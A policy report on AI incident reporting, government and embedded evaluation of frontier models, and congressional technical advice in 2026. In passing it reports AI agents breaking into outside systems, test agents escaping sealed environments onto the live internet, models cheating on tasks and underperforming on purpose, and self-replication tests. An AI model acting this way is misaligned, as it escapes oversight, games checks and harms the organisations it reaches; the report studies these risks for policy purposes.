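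In a letter on 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to move quickly on AI legislation. They cited findings by METR and Redwood Research and wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to MeriTalk. Much of the letter's own evidence came from a review that OpenAI had requested and limited, which illustrates the problem. A day earlier, President Trump had said the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. That authority may be enough to punish a company for a known offence, but it does not ensure that officials learn about a dangerous internal model.

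Two of the signatories, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would require companies to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally. They would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies would also have to submit to independent safety reviews, according to Trahan's office (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

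*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a House committee to work on the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models. The bill was still a proposal when Trahan's office published the letter on 16 September. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

A 72-hour deadline would hardly have changed when the government heard of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. The deadline would have mattered more for the Australian incident. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI found the break-in, notice would have been due by 3 September at the latest, at least a week before it came. But an American law would have required OpenAI to notify the Commerce Department, which would then have had to tell Australia.

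OpenAI took six to ten weeks to discover the Medicare break-in. Better monitoring might have shortened that time, but a reporting deadline would not have. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to keep records that inspectors can check, which would also give companies a reason to review them.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would require companies to report any internal model that, without prompting, had shown it could substantially speed up or automate AI research, even if no one had been harmed. This would directly shorten the access lag.

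### Would reporting cost too much?

Companies worry that confidential reports will leak to competitors. Kwon and Casper consider this concern legitimate, since models and testing methods represent large investments. California already exempts reports from its public records law and tells officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. These rules do not stop hackers, and an office holding detailed reports from every leading laboratory would be an obvious target. Banking, nuclear and drug regulators handle similar secrets, but they need secure facilities and expert staff to do so.

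The risk depends on what the report contains. A competitor would learn little from a notice giving the date of a break-in, the systems affected and whether the break-in was still going on. Full test results for an unreleased model could be much more valuable. IFP thinks the leading companies probably already know most of the general technical information, so publishing it would do them little harm. It still recommends that companies share this information voluntarily, and would make publication a legal requirement only for information about risk management.

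Security can justify delaying publication of the details of an attack, but it is a much weaker reason not to tell the organisation affected. On 6 July, a day after taking the system offline, OpenAI notified a software maker of one of the flaws its agents had exploited. Software companies have long had procedures for such reports. Governments could likewise name an office to receive AI incident reports at any hour, so that urgent warnings do not end up in a general mailbox.

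A reporting threshold set too low could seriously burden companies and officials. OpenAI has reviewed millions of records of its models at work and says that cheating on tasks is a common problem in training and tests. Reporting every case would overwhelm a small agency, but more serious incidents may be manageable. One official spending two weeks on each of the 44 cases that METR documented would need 88 weeks, or a little under two years.

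Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice while they are still dealing with an incident and a fuller report afterwards. Many less urgent matters could wait for a regular report. OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so not all companies oppose more reporting.

A badly designed reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own records, and a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds may search less carefully. Arnold and Llerena recommend setting minimum standards for risk assessments so that companies cannot avoid a report by skipping the assessment. They would also allow companies to submit some information anonymously or in combined form. That would protect companies that look hard for problems,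 but officials might not know which company to call, so an affected government would still need a prompt report that names the company.

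## Can governments test frontier models themselves?

Governments can test frontier models, including unreleased ones, but usually only if the companies agree. Britain's testing body is better funded than America's and publishes many of its results. In 2026 the White House gave American security agencies more control over testing and told the Commerce Department's testers to stop publishing. Congress and the public now learn less from the tests, though officials may learn more.

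### How an evaluation works

Before testing begins, the company and the government agree on access. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five leading American laboratories were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) adds that testing can take place on classified systems, with experts from other agencies.

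The testers then give the model tasks and compare its results with people's. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, has a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. The best models' lead of up to 60% therefore means a score of about

0.38 × 1.6 ≈ 61%,

so even they missed nearly four marks in ten. For longer tasks, such as writing a laboratory protocol, AI graders mark each answer out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. UK AISI checked this scale by having some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory.

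Agents are harder to evaluate. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight won't detect a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

A short test can also miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. UK AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task. If a model can break into a certain system once in every twenty attempts, the chance that it fails all ten is

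0.95^10 ≈ 60%,

and the testers will probably see no success at all. With 60 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 5%. Criminals can keep trying for much longer than a tester with a deadline, and UK AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do.

Finally, the testers report to officials and often to the company, which may be able to fix a weakness before release. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it includes outside testers' findings in the safety documents it publishes with its models "where possible and relevant".

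### What early access adds

A public model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it may measure its safeguards rather than its abilities. Companies frequently give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Tests of these versions show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Getting past them is realistic, because UK AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested.

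Early access can also show how a model reaches its answers. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw written reasoning and a version without guardrails. OpenAI also supplied a guide to help outside testers set up its coding software. UK AISI found that in late 2024, the best available software of this kind raised the success rate on a coding test by almost 40% over a model with only basic tools. A tester who used only basic tools could therefore report that AI lacked an ability customers were already using.

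OpenAI gave outside testers both early and nearly finished versions of its o3 model. Comparing the versions may let a tester see whether later training removed a dangerous ability or only made the model less likely to show it.

Companies attach conditions to this access. METR had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

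Tests of hacking ability can cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had acted on the live internet. In company tests, Anthropic's models also got out of supposedly sealed environments and into other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The testers' records are another danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models on federal systems could attract attackers. A government that wants to test dangerous models therefore has to pay for security as well as for testers.

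### The British and American institutes

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | 2023 | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80 million | $10 million |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with five leading American companies |
| Work so far | Research on more than 30 systems by late 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publication | General trends, and results for some individual models | Halted in June 2026 |

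The British budget figure is an estimate based on the Associated Press report that CAISI's budget is about an eighth as large. The House bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year would therefore make its budget the larger of the two. The figures for work so far are not comparable, because CAISI may have evaluated the same system several times.

CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware. Some members of Congress have drafted bills that would give it that standing, but until one passes, an administration can reorganise CAISI largely as it likes.

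UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows what a testing body can tell the public. Models could do just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and half of them by late 2025. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though UK AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to. Some safeguards also improved. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier.

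The report avoids comparing companies or individual models. A minister can use it to judge how quickly a threat is growing, but not to decide whether a particular model is ready for release. UK AISI's separate results are more useful for that decision. It published results on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, within days of the announcement.

CAISI had a much harder year. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked for Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials were reportedly worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Other researchers with valuable shares may now hesitate to give them up for a government job. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has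 been acting director since.

In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. The instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials had also made CAISI remove its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI argued for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities.

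The White House announced in August that the main work under the order was finished, but the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI was still not publishing. Some of CAISI's work does reach the public through a partner, Scale AI, which in October published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered.

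Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring CAISI more attention and money. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can hardly check whether its findings are being altered or suppressed.

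### The classified benchmark and the 30-day review

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) recommended that the government make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. The June 2026 executive order kept testing voluntary. It put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST, according to its text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The May draft had left Commerce out, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

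The process has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking abilities and decide what result makes a model a *covered frontier model*.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
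4. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. CAISI's tests cover more, including biological and chemical weapons.

The process also works poorly for models that stay inside a company. A developer may ask about a model under development, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so without a planned release there is no date to count from. The order therefore shortens the access lag for models like Mythos, which Anthropic gave to partners, but it may not shorten the lag for a model that only helps the company's own researchers.

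The Congressional Research Service points to other possible gaps. A major developer might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day review.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished designing its voluntary testing framework, but it did not release the document or say how it would test models (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026)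 listed what outsiders did not know.

The need to protect the benchmark explains only part of this secrecy. The order requires the agencies to keep the benchmark classified, but not the framework. The framework includes administrative matters, such as how companies apply and how the government protects their trade secrets. The White House could probably publish most of that without revealing any test questions.

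Without the document, it is also hard to judge how voluntary the process is. In August, Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that it is voluntary in name only. His main evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

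The order does not authorise a compulsory licence, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But a company that had just watched a competitor lose two models overnight would find such a request hard to refuse. The twelve-day delay was a small drawback if the tests were useful. The public cannot tell whether they were, because the government has not published the results.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also fears political abuse. An administration could secretly let one party's national committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the other party's. This example is hypothetical, and the article gives no evidence that anything like it has happened. Published criteria for choosing partners would make such favoritism easier to detect.

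### What should stay secret?

The case for keeping test questions secret is strong. If they become public, developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores will no longer measure what a model can do on new problems. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason. Detailed hacking tasks could also help criminals, and UK AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tests.

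Whether to keep the pass mark secret is a harder question. If companies knew it, they could adjust a model to score just below it. UK AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when instructed to. But Dean Ball objected that a secret pass mark leaves developers guessing. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and adding a public first check, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers know in advance whether to expect a review.

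Keeping results secret does the most harm. If the government publishes nothing, legislators cannot judge whether the testers need more money, independent researchers cannot find mistakes in the tests, and a hospital director has to rely on company statements and news reports to decide how urgently to repair old software. A foreign intelligence service could learn from full results which model to steal and what to use it for. A short notice that a model had passed the threshold on a certain date would reveal much less, especially since companies often advertise their models' hacking abilities.

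The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for giving the NSA too much control. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch an error. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. These are private organisations, such as MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government and already have secure buildings and technical staff. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, so a utility could find out whether it qualifies.

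Assessors from these centres would be independent of the AI companies because they do not need the companies' money. They would be less independent of the government, because most of the centres named in the proposal depend on the Pentagon for work. They could catch a technical error in the benchmark but probably would not be free to disclose it publicly. The published criteria for partners would do more for openness and would be easier to introduce. The Federation admits that the proposal would take time, and the government has only 30 days with each model.

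Secrecy may affect allies too. Conner considers it an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI relies on this kind of access, and Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up its own AI security institute, according to LawAI. If the framework restricts sharing, both institutes might have to wait for a model's public release before testing it.

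### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some dangers depend less on a finished model than on how a company develops and uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether the company monitors its agents properly. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees. It was already preparing to do this work, so it had an interest in recommending it, but the attack supports its argument.

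In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators in on these terms, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees.

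These terms are much better than the ones METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. But even narrow exceptions can cover a lot, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report show.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish the results. Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more doubtful choice because Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has good reason to keep a business partner happy. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a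 laboratory from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, 65 days after Altman promised employee-level access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers all four good choices but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements do not provide that access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and linked them to the accord that it and other companies had signed at the White House in September. That accord calls for outside auditors but does not specify how much they should see. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will go further later, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

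Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. A bank cannot send its inspectors away, but the Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit what their evaluators see or stop using them altogether.

Governments still need their own testers, if only because embedded evaluators work under terms the companies set. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign hackers that they cannot share with a nonprofit. Embedded evaluators, however, can watch how a company uses its models day to day, which CAISI's agreements do not appear to cover. If an evaluator finds something dangerous, officials can read the published report, but they will see the redacted evidence only if the company chooses, or is legally required, to show it to them.

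## How does technical advice reach legislators?

Members of Congress can hear about a new AI model from its developer within days or weeks, but independent studies usually take much longer. Congress closed its own technology office in 1995. Its remaining agencies answer some questions quickly, and outside groups supply or train staff. There is little evidence about which of these channels changes what legislators know or how they vote.

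### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often relied on advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Nine years later Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to have its own experts.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a committee chair could request a study from OTA, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. OTA's board could also request one, as could its director after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and it approved the studies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Staff and outside contractors then gathered evidence, consulted experts and sent their work for peer review. The report set out the options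 without recommending one. The Scientist noted that OTA delivered its reports to Congress and the public at the same time, so a committee could not easily keep an unwelcome one to itself.

OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers. When it closed, it had around 200 staff and cost $22 million a year, which is about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A full study could take 18 months or more. In that time the time horizon grows by a factor of

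2^(18/7) ≈ 6 at a seven-month doubling time, and 2^(18/4) ≈ 23 at four months.

OTA also gave briefings and informal advice, which were faster, but critics complained that some reports arrived after Congress had already made its decision.

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 as part of a push for smaller government led by Newt Gingrich. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, accepted that OTA had done good work but said other agencies could do the same. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, partly because it had criticised President Reagan's missile defence plan. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later said OTA had simply found that the technology would not work as claimed. The Heritage paper praised OTA's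 quality controls. Its main concern was work that OTA's board had neither requested nor reviewed, which suggests that the board's approval gave a study some protection.

Supporters credit OTA with influencing laws on energy, health care and national security, but The Scientist wrote that its reports only occasionally had an identifiable impact. OTA's influence is hard to judge because a report that only lists options can affect a law without anyone being able to prove it.

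Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

The law requires federal agencies to give the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) information on request, so a revived OTA could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the test results that the center no longer publishes. But the law also forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities, which would probably stop it from testing frontier models itself.

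### GAO and the German alternative

GAO, Congress's audit agency, took over some of OTA's work. Its science team had a planned budget of $15 million for 2020, according to Nextgov's *GAO Will Pour $15 Million Into New Tech Assessment Office in 2020* (2019). GAO reported that the team had grown from 49 people in 2019 to 129 by July 2022, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025.

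By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers. It also gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, or nearly two a week. These consultations are probably the quickest independent advice Congress pays for. Full assessments take longer: Congress wanted the results of GAO's first one, on biometric border controls, by June 2002, and GAO published it that November.

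In 1995 Senator Daniel Inouye objected that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. That is less true now, because the team's staff hold 41 PhDs. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. GAO's figures measure how much advice the team gives, but not whether the advice changed a bill or improved anyone's understanding.

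Germany kept its equivalent of OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That is a third of the time a full OTA study could take, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then.

### Fellows in congressional offices

A technical adviser in a legislator's office can answer a question the same day. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places emerging-technology experts in Congress and federal agencies. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. Samuel Hammond, who directs FAI's AI policy work, says staff often come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

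A fellow can explain what a test measured or notice a weak claim in a company's presentation. But a fellow who understands machine learning may know nothing about water plants, and each fellow usually advises only one office. Private funders pay for many of these fellowships, and some of the money comes from the technology industry.

There appears to be no study of whether fellows change what their offices know or the laws those offices write. Such a study would be hard to do well because members who already care about AI are more likely to take a fellow.

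### Private and classified briefings

A company can tell legislators about a new model before the public knows it exists, but it doesn't have to. On 18 March 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark met privately with Republican and Democratic members of the House Homeland Security Committee. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) reports that they discussed how rivals copy AI systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders. Nothing in the article suggests that Clark mentioned Mythos, a model whose existence leaked eight days later.

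On 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the committee's staff a classified briefing on their new models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the sessions covered critical infrastructure security and Chinese distillation of American models. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week.

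Companies brief legislative staff at their own expense and largely decide what to show. In a classified session, they can discuss weaknesses that would help attackers if made public. But the staff cannot check what they heard with an outside expert who lacks a clearance.

Government officials give classified briefings too. By mid-May, General Rudd had briefed Senator Warner and the other leader of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos. Warner's later claim that Mythos had broken into almost all classified systems shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a briefing was wrong or a listener misunderstood it. Briefings also reach few people. Nearly five months after the April sessions, Senator Schumer was still asking for a briefing for all senators.

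### Live demonstrations

On 22 April a research centre backed by the Department of Homeland Security let House members try AI models with their safeguards removed. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), a reprint of a Politico article, says the session was open to all representatives. The models answered dangerous requests that ordinary chatbots refuse. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said afterwards that Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios.

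The presenters had no AI product to sell, so the session was more independent than one run by a company. But members could not tell from it how much the models would help an attacker. To judge that, they would also have needed to know whether the answers were correct and better than what a search engine could find, which is the comparison an uplift study makes.

Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the committee on 13 May, 36 days after the announcement. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that this was one of the first live demonstrations of the model in Congress. Members saw how the model finds and reasons through software flaws, and they asked about CISA's access and the risk to water systems. Some of the members with the most use for the session missed it. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's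 Mythos* lists as absent Ogles; Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat; and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee.

A committee aide said the demonstration had reinforced how urgent it was to give federal cyber defenders the best models. CISA had Mythos by 7 July, 55 days after the demonstration, but it may have got access for other reasons. The evidence that demonstrations work is therefore mostly what members and aides said on the day. Their comments show that they were alarmed or impressed, but don't show whether they understood the models better a month later.

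### Courses and the International AI Safety Report

Training courses are better for general understanding than for urgent questions. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI runs a yearly boot camp for congressional staff. GAO's talks in a House office building had drawn staff from 12 committees and 59 members' offices by March 2025. FAI also co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to learn from AI companies.

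Organisers can easily count how many people attend a course. They could find out whether attendees learned anything by giving them the same short test before the course and a few months after it. This would cost little, but there seem to be no published results of that kind.

The International AI Safety Report gives legislators in many countries the same summary of the evidence. UK AISI provides the secretariat, but the report has independent authors and advisers from many countries, so no single company or government can easily control its conclusions. A full edition comes out only about once a year, so legislators are more likely to find a good account of a long-running dispute in it than an answer about a model released last week.

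The international report has had some visible influence on policy advice. The 2025 California report on frontier AI policy quoted an early version of it, and California adopted SB 53 a few months later. But the state's legislators had many other sources, and it is not clear whether or how the international report affected the law.

### Who pays for the advice?

AI companies have rapidly increased their spending on federal lobbying. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reports a higher total of about $7.5 million, a difference Infobae attributes to accounting methods. Three years earlier, Anthropic had just registered to lobby and spent at least $50,000 in a quarter,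 according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). By the end of September the two companies had spent about $9.4 million, compared with $6 million in all of 2025. Spending on this scale is routine for older technology companies. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

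In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google spent $16.5 million. With the $6 million from Anthropic and OpenAI, the total is $48.5 million, slightly more than the last budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in today's money. The comparison is loose because Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI.

Anthropic has pushed for tighter limits on sharing advanced technology abroad, so Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstates the case when he says all the money is on the side of no regulation. But those limits would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, so a company that favours a rule can still have a financial interest in how Congress writes it.

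A company's advice can also mislead without containing anything false, for instance if a briefing covers the tests a model passed and leaves out the ones it failed. Kosar wants legislators to have a "broker" who can help them understand what they are not being told.

Critics of privately funded fellowships say too many of these programs have links to the technology industry. A fellow who hopes for a job with a funder may hesitate to recommend a rule that would hurt that funder. This concern is reasonable, but there is little public evidence of how often this happens. A member of Congress can reject a fellow's advice, but only if someone else in the office knows enough to question it.

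The main reply is that nobody else pays for the expertise. AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match, and committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, according to a study by the National Academy of Public Administration. Kosar thinks the fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for these people "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

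Congress could afford to do so. GAO stays in touch with 20 committees that have an interest in science and technology. If each hired two technical advisers at a full cost of $250,000 a year, the total would be

20 × 2 × $250,000 = $10 million,

or a tenth of Graves's estimate for a new OTA. Few leading AI researchers would take the job at that price, but a committee mainly needs people who can read an evaluation critically. Britain has already exempted UK AISI from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for technical staff. The harder problem in Washington is political, because voters often think Congress has too many staff already.

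House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write the rules, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the industry, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Developers know more about their models, but writing rules also requires deciding how much risk the public should bear. Developers have no special expertise on that question and a large financial interest in the answer.

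### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November 2026, 29 House members launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The caucus has eight Republicans, including Moran. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers that number notable because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI.

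*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists five tasks for the caucus. It will draft and endorse bills, arrange briefings after serious AI incidents, connect congressional offices with outside experts, make AI safety more prominent in public debate, and give members who do not sit on the relevant committees a way to contribute.

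The briefings after incidents may be the most useful part. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Both had answered in part by 2 September, but neither was as open as the members had demanded, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The caucus plans to bring together developers, technical experts and government officials. If they attend the same session, an expert can challenge a company's account immediately, which is harder when members exchange letters with the company for weeks.

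A caucus is an informal group and cannot force a company to attend or hand over records, while the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could issue subpoenas. The board had equal numbers from each party, which made OTA's studies harder to dismiss as partisan. Nearly three quarters of the caucus's members are Democrats. The caucus is too new to have produced any results.

### One question in a week and in a year

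Suppose a company announces that its new model can attack the control systems of water plants, and a representative wants to know whether the utilities in her state are in danger. We can estimate roughly how long each channel would take to answer her from the events of 2026 and the experience of the older offices.

| Channel | Who pays | Likely time | What she would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow in her office | Often private funders | Same day | An explanation of the published evidence |
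| GAO consultation | Taxpayers | Probably days | An independent expert's opinion |
| Company briefing | The company | Days if the company is willing; 16 days for the Mythos staff briefing | The company's own evidence |
| Live demonstration | The company or government | 36 days for Mythos | A vivid example |
| Letter to the company | Taxpayers | 23 days for partial answers in August | Written statements she can quote |
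| Parliamentary study on the German model | Taxpayers | About 6 months | A broad independent study |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments | Up to a year | A summary of the science |
| Full OTA study | Taxpayers | 18 months or more | Detailed policy options |

By Friday a fellow could read the company's safety document and check whether an independent tester had confirmed the claim, as UK AISI did within days for Mythos. The fellow could also ask GAO whether the tests involved realistic equipment and active defenders, then ask the company any remaining questions. The representative would have a fair idea of whether the model was dangerous but not know how many plants in her state it could attack.

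Independent investigations may reach legislators faster than formal studies, even if they do not lead to a law. Ten House members cited the METR and Redwood Research review in a September letter to their leaders, only 20 days after the review came out, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

She needs a study to find out about her state's plants. GAO might be able to survey utilities within a year to learn what equipment they use, how quickly they install fixes and whether they can operate by hand. By then the time horizon would be three to eight times as long, so any findings about the original model would be out of date, but most of the pumps and control systems would still be in place. She should therefore request the study in the first week and ask GAO to concentrate on the plants.

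## How can security planners prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet?

Planners can prepare for AI capabilities without knowing when they will arrive. They can work out responses in advance, decide what evidence should trigger them, and begin now on measures that would help in almost any future. Several governments have tried scenarios and exercises, but there is little public sign that these have led to finished plans.

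### Why one forecast is not enough

The median date for human-level AI is 2032 in the IST survey and 2050 in the FRI survey. Different definitions explain much of that gap, but even under a single definition, the dates FRI's experts thought plausible were decades apart. Forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI progress so far.

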